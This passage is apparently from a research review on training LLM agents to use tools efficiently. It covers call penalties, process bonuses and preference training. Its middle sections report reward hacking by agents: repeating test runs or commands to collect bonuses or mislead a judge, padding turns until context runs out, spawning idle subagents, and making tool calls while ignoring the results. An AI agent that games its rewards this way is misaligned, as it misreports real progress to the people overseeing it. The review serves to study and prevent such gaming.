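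The last element is an effort tag in the prompt. Near the budget, the penalty for a call is 2.25 times as large under the "low" tag as under the "high" tag, which also gives more partial credit for evidence. Users can pick a tag after training, so one set of weights offers two trade-offs between the number of calls and success.

### What CARE-PO saved and what it lost

Each cell gives the success rate on GAIA's 165 validation questions and the average number of calls, over three runs.

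| Model | Untrained | OTC-PO | CARE-PO, low effort | CARE-PO, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 27.5%, 8.27 | 28.1%, 4.14 | 31.9%, 5.01 | 31.9%, 7.60 |
| 9B | 40.2%, 8.26 | 40.6%, 5.01 | 39.8%, 3.42 | 43.8%, 4.44 |
| 27B | 51.3%, 10.66 | 52.1%, 5.57 | 57.4%, 5.20 | 54.7%, 6.12 |

Five of the six CARE-PO results beat the untrained model on both measures, and the sixth roughly matches its success rate with 59% fewer calls. The high tag raised the success rate only for the 9-billion-parameter model; the 27-billion-parameter model did better with the low tag. The comparison lacks a model trained on the same tasks with an outcome reward alone, so some of the improvement over the untrained models could come from reinforcement learning in general, and outcome-only training might have reached a higher success rate.

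For the 9-billion-parameter model, more than half of the reduction in calls came from attempts that had previously run to the 20-call limit, nearly all of which had failed. But a judge model classed 21% of the calls that disappeared under the low tag as necessary, which is about one of the roughly three necessary calls per question. By that judge's standard, the agent did skip some needed work, although its success rate on GAIA hardly changed.

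The 9-billion-parameter model did worse under both tags on four other question sets, where most questions combine just two facts and there are fewer wasted calls to cut. On 2Wiki, its success rate fell from 75.8% to 70.4% with high effort and 63.2% with low effort. OTC-PO reached 70.6% there at the same model size, better than low-effort CARE-PO. On Bamboogle, low-effort CARE-PO made only half a call per question and answered about 43% correctly, compared with more than 60% before training.

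At the other two sizes, OTC-PO was the method that lowered accuracy. It cut the 4-billion-parameter model's calls on HotpotQA from 2.89 to 0.77 per question, and accuracy fell from 45.2% to 30.6%. With CARE-PO's low setting, the model made 1.25 calls per question and accuracy stayed at 44.8%. This suggests that CARE-PO cut redundant searches, while OTC-PO, which left the model with about half a call less per question, also cut searches it needed.

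OTC-PO's training run at 27 billion parameters collapsed, with the agent averaging 0.01 calls per attempt after step 300. Ye and colleagues therefore used an earlier checkpoint for the table above. In a longer run of 1,000 steps, OTC-PO collapsed again and its success rate on the training tasks fell, while CARE-PO leveled off at about three calls. OTC-PO did not collapse at 4 or 9 billion parameters, but the 27-billion-parameter runs used a higher learning rate, so size may not be the only cause.

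It's also unclear which part of CARE-PO prevented the collapse, because no run removed only the injected attempt or replaced only the fixed budget. Ye and colleagues removed the penalty for missing evidence at 9 billion parameters, while keeping the partial credit. The success rate barely changed (39.6% against 39.8%), and the average number of calls rose from 3.42 to 4.00, with the increase confined to wrong answers. The penalty was meant to stop agents from quitting too early, but agents trained with it made fewer calls on failed attempts, which is weak support for it as a safeguard.

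### Budgets stated only in the prompt

Ye and colleagues also tried to reduce calls by prompting the 9-billion-parameter model instead of training it. When the prompt stated a call budget, the model's success rate on GAIA fell from 40.2% to 35.4%, and its calls rose slightly, from 8.26 to 8.50. The low-effort tag alone reduced calls to 7.01, but success also fell, to 37.0%.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) tested this on When2Tool, a benchmark in which models can often solve the easy tasks without tools but usually need them for the hard ones. Prompting models to make fewer calls reduced both needed and unneeded calls, and each saved call lowered accuracy more on hard tasks than on easy ones. Asking the model to reason first about whether it needed a tool helped on easy tasks. With that prompt, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lost 6.6 points of accuracy per saved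 call on easy tasks and 34.7 on hard ones. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because it wrote that it would call a tool but never produced a valid call.

### Keeping efficiency behind correctness

Another approach changes how the trainer combines the correctness and efficiency signals, without changing the tasks or budgets. HDPO, the method in *Act Wisely* (Yan, Tong and colleagues, 2026), computes one advantage for correctness over the whole group of attempts and a second for efficiency over the correct attempts only. An attempt with $T$ calls has an efficiency score of $1/(T+1)$. If fewer than two attempts are correct, the efficiency advantage is zero. HDPO multiplies the efficiency advantage by 0.15 before combining it with the correctness advantage.

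For the group with correct answers after 2 and 6 searches and wrong ones after 1 and 8, the combined advantages are +1.15 and +0.85 for the correct answers and −1 for both wrong ones, if the correctness reward ignores formatting. The wrong answer after 1 search therefore gains nothing from using fewer searches. If all four attempts are correct and use 2, 4, 6 and 8 searches, the advantages range from +0.24 to −0.15 instead of from +1.34 to −1.34, so the weight still limits the effect of search count.

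It also works in mixed groups, where a single combined reward has the opposite weakness. With that reward, a penalty of 0.001 per search makes the advantages of the two correct attempts differ by only 0.008, too little to reduce waste. Yan and colleagues argue that this is why mild penalties fail, while strong ones suppress needed calls.

Yan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images with code and search tools. It used tools at a rate of 2%, compared with 98% after ordinary GRPO. Averaged over five benchmarks, accuracy was 75.4% with no efficiency term, 76.5% with a weight of 0.10, 77.7% with 0.15 and 75.8% with 0.20. They attribute the drop at 0.20 to skipped calls that the agent needed, but their ablation doesn't include tool use at each weight. The agent did this well while hardly using its tools, so the benchmarks probably contain few questions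 on which skipping a call would lower accuracy.

Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, object to gating because it discards differences among failed attempts. Their method, PAPO, keeps the efficiency signal for every attempt but limits it when it conflicts with correctness. If $A_c$ is the advantage for correctness and $A_e$ the one for efficiency, the combined advantage is

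$$A = \begin{cases}A_c + \alpha A_e & \text{if } A_c A_e \ge 0\\ A_c\left[1-\tanh\left(\alpha|A_e|/|A_c|\right)\right] & \text{if } A_c A_e < 0,\end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on efficiency. With $\alpha = 1$, a correct but wasteful attempt with $A_c = +1$ and $A_e = -1.5$ would get −0.5 from a simple sum. PAPO gives it about +0.09. The trainer then normalizes the results once more, which can change signs but can't move a wrong attempt above a correct one in the same group.

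The guarantee doesn't cover groups in which every attempt fails. In such a group $A_c$ is zero for every attempt, so the first line of the formula applies and only the efficiency term is left. That term isn't gated in the tool experiments, so four failures with 1 to 4 calls on a task with a budget of 3 would give the agent the same push toward giving up as they would under an additive charge.

PPO needs an extra component because efficiency and correctness can agree at one token and conflict at the next. Yuan and colleagues give the value model two outputs, or heads. One predicts the remaining correctness reward and the other the remaining efficiency reward. The trainer computes an advantage from each output and combines the two advantages at each token. Yuan and colleagues tested both versions on When2Tool with an 8-billion-parameter model. The plain GRPO and PPO rows below use the sum of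 the two rewards, not correctness alone.

| Training | All tasks: accuracy | Calls | Hard tasks: accuracy | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 1.40 | 75.7% | 1.47 |
| GRPO | 87.7% | 0.33 | 82.2% | 0.69 |
| *GDPO* | 86.9% | 0.25 | 76.9% | 0.52 |
| PAPO with GRPO | 89.9% | 0.33 | 84.9% | 0.71 |
| PPO | 86.3% | 0.37 | 77.8% | 0.73 |
| PAPO with PPO | 88.9% | 0.56 | 79.6% | 0.96 |

*GDPO* made the fewest calls on hard tasks and had the lowest accuracy there of any trained model. The trade-off is clearer in a smaller model with 1.7 billion parameters, where GRPO solved 66.2% of the hard tasks with an average of 0.65 calls per task, and PAPO solved 74.6% with 0.87. Under PPO, though, PAPO weighted efficiency at 0.3 while the plain version weighted the two rewards equally, so a smaller penalty on calls could explain part of the gain.

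Additive GRPO did not collapse on these tasks. The untrained model already solved most of them, so groups of eight failures were probably rare. The harm was larger when Yuan and colleagues rewarded short answers to competition mathematics. The score of PPO with added rewards fell from 56.7% to 23.3% on the thirty AIME 2024 problems, while PAPO with PPO scored 53.3%.

### Charging less on harder tasks

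A penalty on calls can also depend on how often the agent succeeds. *AdaTIR* penalizes calls only on correct attempts, and only when more than 20% of the attempts in a group succeed. With groups of 16, the penalty applies once four attempts are correct, so only the hardest tasks are exempt. Fang and Sun also cap the efficiency advantage at 99% of the correctness advantage plus a constant, then multiply it by 0.9. When every attempt succeeds, the correctness advantage is zero, so the cap depends only on the constant.

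The training cut a 7-billion-parameter model's calls on school mathematics from 0.83 to 0.02 per problem, and accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.8%. On AIME 2024, calls fell from 2.02 to 1.45 while accuracy rose from 33.8% to 37.1%. On AMC, an easier competition, calls fell from 1.44 to 1.02 and accuracy fell from 74.7% to 72.3%. Search agents reduced their searches only slightly, with a 3-billion-parameter model going from 1.00 to 0.95 per question.

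Fang and Sun also tested without tools, which could show whether penalizing tool calls improves a model's own reasoning. In that test, their model beat the outcome-trained one by 4.8 points on AIME 2024. This gives some support to Wang and colleagues' claim that unpenalized tool use weakens a model's own reasoning, but the benchmark has only thirty problems.

Without the cap, one training run became unstable at around step 1,100. A 1.5-billion-parameter model then averaged 0.27 calls on AIME 2025 and solved 20.0% of the problems. With the cap, it averaged 0.70 calls and solved 26.7%, the same as with no charge, but the gap between the capped and uncapped results is only two problems. The evidence that the paper's method beats OTC-PO is even weaker, because the paper compares an OTC-PO agent allowed three calls with an *AdaTIR* agent allowed one.

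In *Learning When Not to Act*, a June 2026 study of what they call tool abuse, Chen, Tang and colleagues noticed that trained agents almost never attempt a question without tools, so training can't reveal when tools are unnecessary. Their method, EAPO, makes the agent answer without tools in at least 2 of the 16 attempts at each question, by forbidding tools in the prompt and disabling them. CARE-PO instead adds an attempt with many calls, to show an agent that has stopped calling tools what a call could have achieved.

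EAPO multiplies each attempt's reward by

$$d + (1-d)\,e^{-(m - m_{\min})},$$

where $d$ is the share of attempts that failed and $m_{\min}$ is the fewest calls in a correct attempt. One call above the minimum costs a correct answer 8% of its reward if 2 of the 16 attempts succeed, 32% if half do, and 63% if all do. If every attempt fails, the charge vanishes. A lucky guess without tools still sets $m_{\min}$ to zero, but only for that group, and it matters little on a task where most attempts fail.

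On four sets of research questions, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51.6% (measured by word overlap with the reference) with 2.08 calls, compared with 46.8% and 2.87 calls for GRPO. Without the adjusted reward, it made 3.49 calls on HotpotQA instead of 1.99 and scored about three points lower. On mathematics, the method made slightly more calls than GRPO, 0.99 per problem against 0.96. Even on school problems, the model made about one call each. The forced attempts without tools used a different prompt, so the model may have learned to manage without tools mainly when told to. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks consist mostly of hard problems and that measuring tool abuse requires problems ranging from easy to hard.

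### Matching safeguards to causes

The table applies each formula to the three situations that lead agents to stop calling tools. "Full strength" means GRPO's normalization cancels the size of the charge.

| Method | Every attempt fails | Every attempt succeeds | One correct guess without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive charge | Favors giving up, at full strength | Favors fewest calls, at full strength | Ranks first in its group |
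| OTC-PO with GRPO | No push | Favors fewest calls, at full strength | Sets the target to zero from then on |
| HDPO | No push | Favors fewest calls, at a weight of 0.15 | Ranks first, with a small bonus |
| PAPO with GRPO | Favors giving up, at full strength | Favors fewest calls, at full strength | Ranks first in its group |
| *AdaTIR* | No push | Favors fewest calls, up to a fixed cap | Gains only if over 20% succeed |
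| EAPO | No push | Favors fewest calls, at full strength | Gains less on harder tasks |
| CARE-PO | Favors attempts that found evidence | Favors lowest cost, at full strength | Costs a full budget |

A gate is enough to handle groups in which every attempt fails, and it adds no overhead. Groups in which every attempt succeeds need a separate, weighted efficiency advantage or a cap. Discarding those groups would be even safer, but it would remove the pressure to make fewer calls on the easiest tasks, where extra calls are most likely to be wasteful. Only CARE-PO penalizes the agent for failing to look for evidence, which requires a successful attempt at every training task and a list of what that attempt found.

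Almost all of these results come from question answering, mathematics or short tool use. *AdaTIR* allowed up to four calls in its main experiments, the When2Tool experiments allowed up to four rounds of tool use, and CARE-PO allowed up to twenty calls. None of the methods was tested on tasks like those in AppWorld, where an agent may work for fifty turns or more, or on repairing a large program. In program repair, the easiest step to skip may be a final run of the tests, which usually finds nothing wrong.

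## Do agents perform the rewarded habits instead of the task?

A trainer can add a bonus for running the tests to discourage a coding agent from skipping its final test run, but the agent can collect that bonus more than once. Suppose a solved task earns 1, each test run earns 0.05, and the harness stops every attempt at 100 steps. An agent that fixes the bug and submits after four test runs earns 1.2, while one that runs the tests at every step and never submits earns 5.

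In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles near its starting point, because part of every lap led toward the goal and earned reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, describe a similar case in which a soccer agent rewarded for touching the ball learned to stay beside it and vibrate. They then work out which bonus rewards avoid this problem.

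### Bonuses that cancel out

Their solution is potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and the bonus for each step is the change in potential:

$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

Over an attempt of $T$ steps, every potential between the first and the last enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The discounted bonuses therefore add up to

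$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If every final state has a potential of zero, the shaping rewards add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$. This sum depends only on where the agent started, so it adds the same amount to every policy's return and can't change which policy is best. With no discounting and a potential that rises near the goal, a cyclist that rode toward the goal and then back to where it started would lose exactly the reward it had gained.

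Conversely, for any bonus that doesn't have this form, there is some environment in which the bonus makes a worse policy the most rewarding one. Roughly, such a bonus gives different totals for two routes between the same states, and task rewards can be chosen so that the route with the smaller bonus is slightly better. This is a worst-case result, so such a bonus may do no harm on a particular task, but the designer can't know that without knowing the task.

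For the test runs, suppose the potential is 0.3 whenever the agent has tested the current version of its code, and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the first run earns 0.3 and a second run of the same code earns nothing. If the agent then edits the code, it loses 0.3, because the new code is untested. It also loses 0.3 when it submits tested code, because the final state must have a potential of zero. The agent can't gain by repeating tests, but it also has no lasting reason to test, because the bonus only moves some credit to an earlier step. If the trainer removes the deduction at submission, the agent earns 0.3 once for submitting tested code, however often it ran the tests. That bonus changes which behavior is best, so the theorem no longer covers it.

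Most process bonuses fall outside the theorem because they reward an act without subtracting the reward later. An agent that searches ten times gets ten times the bonus of one that searches once, and the same applies to turns that a judge rates as useful. Sometimes the designer wants to change how policies rank. A penalty on tool calls, for example, is meant to rank a short correct attempt above a long one, which potential-based shaping can't do.

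Another obstacle is that GRPO can cancel out a potential-based bonus. All attempts at a task start from the same state, so without discounting, the bonus adds the same constant to each attempt's total reward, and subtracting the group average removes it. The bonus can affect training only if the trainer credits each step separately. Setlur and colleagues credit their progress rewards step by step, and the gains and losses in those rewards cancel in the same way.

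### A judge for every turn

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, tested a process reward that doesn't cancel. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit movie trailers and had a judge model score every turn. They built 797 tasks from 49 films and their released trailers, and kept 81 of the tasks, from six films, for testing. The four types of task follow the stages of an editor's work:

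- Content Selection: pick the shots that fit a description from a pool of 21 to 36 candidates.
- Narrative Sequencing: put shuffled shots in order.
- Rough Cut: choose where each shot starts and ends, to fit a target length.
- Fine Cut: add dialogue, music and transitions to a finished sequence of pictures, then render the result.

A program scores the first two types against the released trailer. Rough Cut combines a program's score with a score from a judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Fine Cut uses only the judge model's score.

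A different model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored the turns. A turn earned +1 for new relevant information, a verified correction or an edit that clearly advanced the task. It earned 0 for routine work and −1 for an error, a false claim of having verified something, or persistent repetition. The trainer averaged three verdicts to get a score $r_{i,t}$ for turn $t$ of attempt $i$. It then compared that score with the scores at the same turn number in other attempts at the task:

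$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{out}} + \lambda\,\frac{r_{i,t} - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}.$$

Here $A_i^{\text{out}}$ is GRPO's usual advantage for the outcome, $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores at turn $t$, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the process reward. One agent trained with $\lambda = 0.5$ for all 50 updates. For another, the weight stayed at 0.5 up to update 20, then fell to 0.36 at update 21, 0.06 at update 25 and zero from update 30.

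| Measure on the test tasks | Untrained | Outcome only | Fixed process weight | Decayed process weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content Selection | 0.657 | 0.821 | 0.482 | 0.804 |
| Narrative Sequencing | 0.303 | 0.500 | about 0.46 | 0.552 |
| Rough Cut | 0.205 | 0.356 | 0.276 | 0.348 |
| Fine Cut | 0.152 | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| All tasks | 0.284 | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |
| Turns per attempt | 41.7 | 45.1 | 82.4 | 56.9 |
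| Tool calls per attempt | 61.4 | 52.2 | 165.8 | 99.5 |
| Truncated attempts | 1.5% | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |

With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising during training while the outcome reward fell after update 30. The fixed-weight agent looked at more footage than the outcome-only agent but often ran out of turns or context before it delivered anything, and an attempt without a valid file scores zero. It took about 85 of the 100 allowed turns to put shots in order, while the untrained model needed about 15. On Content Selection, it scored close to 0.478, the score for selecting every candidate.

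The judge gave no reward for repeating an unchanged check. But it also gave none for a valid output file by itself, which may explain why the agent kept looking. Suppose eight attempts reach turn 30. Six inspect new footage and earn +1, while two write their answer and earn 0. The process term then adds 0.27 to the advantage of each inspecting turn and subtracts 0.81 from that of each writing turn. Training therefore makes the writing turn less likely unless the attempt's outcome advantage is above 0.81.

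The decayed weight gave the best overall score, and Fine Cut accounts for about 0.030 of its 0.034 lead over outcome-only training. On the other three types, the two agents scored nearly the same. Trajectory-level credit is also least informative on Fine Cut. In the untrained model's attempts, the judge rated 17% of Fine Cut turns positive and 36% negative, compared with 55% and 9% for Content Selection.

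The study has weaknesses that matter to anyone copying the schedule. Zhao and colleagues trained each version once, and they started the decayed run from the fixed run's checkpoint at update 20. They chose the decay period after seeing when the fixed run went wrong, which a developer with a new task couldn't do. The Fine Cut scores also depend entirely on a judge from the same model family as the model that scored the turns.

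The study also counted how often the agent's reasoning contained phrases such as "wait" or "my mistake". Such phrases appeared in 19% of turns with outcome-only training, 25% with the fixed weight and 36% with the decayed one. The turn judge didn't see the agent's separate reasoning text, so the process reward changed that text without grading it. The count doesn't measure how often the agent corrected an error.

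Denser guidance alone did not raise the score. In two further runs, a frozen copy of the original model was given extra information, and training pulled the agent's choice of each token toward that copy's. The agent scored 0.277, slightly below the untrained model, when the extra information was the reference answers, and 0.044 when it was another model's suggestions for the next action. These runs sampled one attempt per task instead of eight, so they also had much less data.

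### Extra calls, reruns and unread results

Qin, Tan, He and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of failure when they rewarded an agent for the number of tool calls it made. In *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins*, they trained a 32-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems with a code interpreter. Without a bonus for tool calls, the agent's early programs failed because of missing imports and undefined variables, and it soon stopped using code. With a constant bonus, it learned to use the interpreter but kept adding turns until its context had no room left for an answer, and accuracy dropped sharply. Their method, SPEAR, reduces the weight of the bonus during training.

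SPEAR also trains on the agent's own past successes, so its overall gains don't isolate the effect of the bonus. Adding the decaying bonus to this training raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 56.9% to 60.1%. In ALFWorld, it raised a 1.5-billion-parameter GRPO agent's success rate from 77.3% to 88.9% but lowered a 7-billion-parameter agent's from 90.6% to 85.2%. The larger agent may not have needed the bonus to explore.

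Agents can also repeat an action to satisfy a judge. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents that first write a plan and then carry it out in stages, such as reproducing a bug or verifying a fix. The system uses the proof language Lean to state the conditions for completing each stage. Code checks some of these conditions, and a language model judges the rest. If a condition called for repeated rounds of fixing and retrying, the agent could mislead the judge by running the same test command several times.

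Their remedy is a set of rules that can lower a step's reward but never raise it. The rules penalize the third consecutive run of a command, commands that only wait or print fixed text, and any command repeated within a stage when nothing has changed since it last ran. An agent can therefore rerun its tests after an edit without penalty, even if the result is the same, which avoids a weakness of Dupty and colleagues' penalty for repeated observations. But an agent could still escape the rule on repeated commands by making a pointless edit between two runs, and it would be penalized for rerunning an unreliable test to see whether the failure recurs.

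The stage reward is too small to rank a failure above a success. A successful attempt earns 1.5 for steps in a completed stage and 0.5 for steps in an incomplete one, while a failed attempt earns −0.8 and −1.2, respectively. Any penalized step earns −1 or less, even in a successful attempt. The trainer uses these process signals only when every attempt in a group fails or at least 75% succeed. Otherwise, it uses the outcome alone.

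After 30 training steps, a 9-billion-parameter agent solved 56.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified with the penalties and 49.4% without them, compared with 44.0% before training. Without the penalties, repeated commands rose 67% above the untrained model's level, but with them they almost disappeared. Training without the penalties still improved the agent, so the stage reward didn't ruin training as the fixed weight did in video editing. Some of the 6.6-point difference could also come from the information the penalties give about individual steps, apart from any gaming they prevent.

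*OPENREWARD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent to compare two long answers and choose one. The agent can search Wikipedia, scientific papers or medical literature before deciding. It earns a reward for a correct verdict, plus a bonus if it also chose the right tool. When Hu and colleagues gave the bonus regardless of the verdict, the agent searched excessively in both training and testing. When they removed the bonus altogether, it avoided searching and its accuracy fell. They show these results in training curves but give no search counts, so the size of the problem is unclear.

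Extra calls can also raise an agent's reward when the number of calls is not itself rewarded. In *Synthesize and Reward*, half a point of the reward depends on how many steps of a known solution the agent's calls cover. For a four-call solution, a penalty starts after six calls. Each further call subtracts 0.0125, while covering one more step adds 0.125. The penalty discourages aimless calls, but a guess still raises the expected reward if it has more than a 10% chance of covering a missing step.

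Removing this penalty lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's score on multi-turn function calling from 29.0 to 25.0, and its scores on two other benchmarks by 0.1 and about 1.6 points. Keeping the penalty but removing the slack in the budget lowered scores more on two of the three benchmarks, with function calling falling to 22.4. The ablation results include scores but not call counts, so they don't show directly how many unnecessary calls the penalty prevented.

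Kimi K2.5 needed a similar safeguard for parallel work. According to its 2026 technical report, the developers gave the main agent a bonus for creating subagents because it tended to revert to doing everything itself. An agent can earn that bonus by starting many subagents with no useful work to do. The developers call this spurious parallelism. They therefore added a second bonus for subagents finishing their subtasks, and reduced the weights on both bonuses to zero during training. They also counted an attempt's steps along its critical path, so splitting a task helped only if it shortened the longest branch, though idle subagents could still leave that count unchanged.

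Agents can make empty tool calls even without a process bonus. In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied research agents rewarded only for a correct answer and valid formatting. They retrained an existing agent, DeepResearcher, with more tools, and it sent 94.6% of its calls to web search and 3.2% to the browser that opens pages. They call this tool-call hacking, but heavy use of one tool doesn't prove that the agent ignored the results. In a more direct test, they replaced everything a tool returned with the word "content". In the example they print, DeepResearcher moved on after writing that it had found the information.

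Their own method requires the agent to state after each tool result whether it was helpful and, if so, to cite the documents it used. To test whether that verdict depends on the evidence, the trainer replaces the cited documents with unrelated text and measures the change in the probability of "helpful". If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the agent receives a reward of 0.7 for that test, and if it stays at 0.9, the reward is zero. When the agent has called a result unhelpful, the trainer inserts a relevant-looking passage and rewards a rise in the probability of "helpful". Compared with counting checks, this method comes closer to measuring whether a check could have changed the agent's conclusion. However, it tests only the stated verdict, and the agent could still ignore the evidence in its later reasoning.

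The resulting agent did better than the retrained DeepResearcher on all seven question sets. On HotpotQA, a judge model accepted 67.2% of its answers, compared with 61.7% of DeepResearcher's. The agent had also learned from worked examples by GPT-5 before reinforcement learning, so the rewards may not explain the whole difference. The reward also has a bias toward searching. It averages the scores for citations, the evidence test and the answer, so a correct answer from memory earns at most a third of a point. A wrong answer with valid citations earns a third for the citations alone. But repeating a search doesn't increase the citation score, because that score is an average over steps.

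### What each remedy prevents

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it still allows | Most direct evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate: bonus only with a correct outcome | Earning the bonus on failed attempts | Padding a correct attempt | A judge agent searched too much without the gate |
| Cap on the total bonus | Earning more through endless repetition | Repetition up to the cap | The same agent searched too much although its bonus was bounded |
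| Decay to zero | Competition with the outcome reward late in training | Habits that outlast the bonus | Video editing: 0.447 with decay, 0.334 with a fixed weight |
| Penalty with no matching bonus | Earning reward through the penalized act | Tricks that the rules miss, or stopping early | Coding: 56.0% with the penalties, 49.4% without |
| Opposed metric | The excess that the second metric measures | Any excess that still earns more than it costs | Function calling: 29.0 with the penalty, 25.0 without |

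A gate works best when repetition can't increase the bonus. If every attempt in a group is correct and each check adds a gated bonus, GRPO scales even a tiny bonus up to full strength, as it does with a penalty for calls. This pushes the agent to run more checks on tasks it already solves. A one-time bonus for submitting tested code avoids this because every attempt that tested its code gets the same amount.

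Caps have the least supporting evidence. In *OPENREWARD*, the tool term could add at most half a point even without the gate, and the agent still searched too much. A cap has to be small relative to the outcome reward, and even then a failed attempt can earn the bonus unless the trainer also adds a gate.

Decaying the process reward has the clearest experimental support, but it needs a rule for when to start. Ma and colleagues tie the decay to accuracy instead of the number of updates. At first, the answer part of their reward mostly measures whether the cited evidence supports the answer. As the agent's average accuracy rises, correctness counts for more. With a fixed mix, the agent learned more slowly and scored lower at the end. But if accuracy falls, their rule raises the weight on evidence again. In the video-editing run, where too much process reward seems to have caused the decline,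 a rule like this would have increased the weight on process when it needed to fall.

An agent can also keep a habit after the bonus for it ends. The video-editing agent whose process-reward weight decayed was trained on outcomes alone for its last 20 updates, but still made almost twice as many tool calls as the agent that never had a process reward. SPEAR's 7-billion-parameter search agent averaged more than 14 calls per question, which Qin and colleagues attribute to the early encouragement to explore. The SPEAR agent beat *Search-R1* on questions that combine several facts, scoring 46.9% against 37.0% on HotpotQA, but did worse on two of the three sets of simpler questions. A developer who pays for each call would therefore still need to limit or penalize calls after the bonus ends.

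## Can preference training do the same job as online reinforcement learning?

A developer who wants an agent to make fewer tool calls may already have the data for preference training in a log of attempts at the same tasks, with different outcomes and lengths. The developer marks which attempts are better and trains the model on those labels with DPO or KTO. The agent doesn't run tools during this training, which avoids much of the expense of PPO and GRPO. Researchers disagree about whether an agent can learn as much from old attempts as from new ones.

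### Turning a step count into pairs

The usual rule ranks a correct trajectory above a wrong one, and the shorter of two correct trajectories above the longer. For the four earlier attempts (two correct, with 2 and 6 searches, and two wrong, with 1 and 8), this gives five pairs, three of which show what an agent can learn.

| Preferred | Rejected | Possible lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 2 searches | Correct, 6 searches | Reach the same answer with fewer searches |
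| Correct, 6 searches | Wrong, 1 search | Keep searching instead of guessing |
| Correct, 2 searches | Wrong, 8 searches | Be correct, or merely be brief |

The last pair is ambiguous because the preferred attempt is both correct and short. A dataset full of such pairs can unintentionally train the agent to favor short attempts.

Before training, the model matches its reference policy, so all five pairs have equal weight. Wins minus losses come to +3 for the correct attempt with 2 searches, +1 for the correct attempt with 6, and −2 for each wrong attempt, regardless of how many searches it used.

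The rule can still teach the agent to skip useful searches, because it ranks single attempts. Take again the agent that is right 80% of the time from memory and 90% after one search, and suppose the trainer pairs one attempt of each kind. Both attempts are right in 72% of pairs, and the rule then prefers the one from memory because it is shorter. Only the attempt from memory is right in another 8% of pairs, and only the attempt with a search is right in 18%. The rule therefore prefers the attempt from memory in 80 of every 98 ranked pairs, although searching halves the error rate.

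With an explicit reward, the designer could make the penalty per search small. DPO doesn't use how much better one attempt is than the other, so the designer has to change the mix of pairs instead. If the designer kept only one in eight of the pairs in which both attempts are correct, pairs favoring the search would outnumber pairs favoring no search by 18 to 17.

Length also affects the loss itself, because DPO sums log-probabilities over every token the agent wrote. If each token's log-probability changes by 0.01, the total changes by 5 for a 500-token attempt and by 20 for a 2,000-token one, so long attempts can dominate the update. *TriPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark for embodied agents, normalizes its DPO loss for length and chooses pairs by correctness and solution quality, not length.

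It can also be unclear which attempt is shorter when one makes more tool calls and the other takes more turns. *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark of efficient task completion, has annotators compare successful attempts at the same request, including pairs with this trade-off. It converts their choices into separate penalties for calls and turns. The penalties are part of an evaluation metric, but a developer could also use them to rank training pairs.

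### An efficiency bonus inside KTO

*DEPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) separates efficiency into tokens per step and steps per task. An agent can improve on one while getting worse on the other.

Their trajectories come from a tree search in which DeepSeek-V3 tries different actions and returns to the promising ones. They trained on WebShop, a simulated shop, and BabyAI, a grid world with instructions such as "go to the red ball". Trajectories with a reward of at least 0.9 in BabyAI, or exactly 1 in WebShop, count as desirable, and those between 0.7 and 0.9 as undesirable. A further filter puts trajectories of fewer than seven steps in the desirable set and those of more than seven in the undesirable set. GPT-4.1 mini then rewrites the agent's reasoning, and the desirable trajectories end up with fewer tokens per step.

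The model first imitates some of the desirable trajectories, which gives a policy $\pi_{\text{BC}}$ (for "behavioral cloning"). KTO then trains it on both sets, with a bonus added to the log-ratio of each desirable trajectory $\tau$:

$$r_\theta(\tau) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid \tau_t)}{\pi_{\text{BC}}(a_t\mid \tau_t)} + b(\tau), \qquad b(\tau) = \frac{\alpha_1}{\overline{T}_{\text{token}}(\tau)} + \frac{\alpha_2}{T_{\text{step}}(\tau)}.$$

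Here $a_t$ is the action, $\tau_t$ is the history before it, $\overline{T}_{\text{token}}$ is the average number of tokens per step, and $T_{\text{step}}$ is the number of steps. Undesirable trajectories get no bonus. Both weights are 3 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 2 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. For a trajectory of 4 steps averaging 35 tokens each, the Llama model's bonus is 0.09 for tokens and 0.75 for steps.

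As the formula stands, the bonus slightly weakens the update at the start of training, despite its name. It doesn't depend on the model's weights, so no update can increase it. It only shifts a trajectory along KTO's logistic curve, whose slope sets the size of the update. The curve is steepest at zero, where training starts, so the shift reduces the slope. With $\beta = 0.2$, the update shrinks by about 0.7% for the 4-step trajectory and 0.3% for a 6-step one, so the shorter trajectory gets the weaker push. The order reverses only after a trajectory's log-ratio has fallen below KTO's reference point by roughly the size of the bonus.

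In Chen and colleagues' ablation, the Llama model took more steps with only the bonus for fewer steps than under plain KTO, 12.48 against 10.14 in BabyAI and 9.27 against 8.96 in WebShop. This result fits the formula better than it fits their description of the bonus as amplifying the preference for efficient trajectories. Much of the saving probably comes from the labels, which already favor short trajectories.

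Each cell below gives the result after imitation, after plain KTO and after DEPO.

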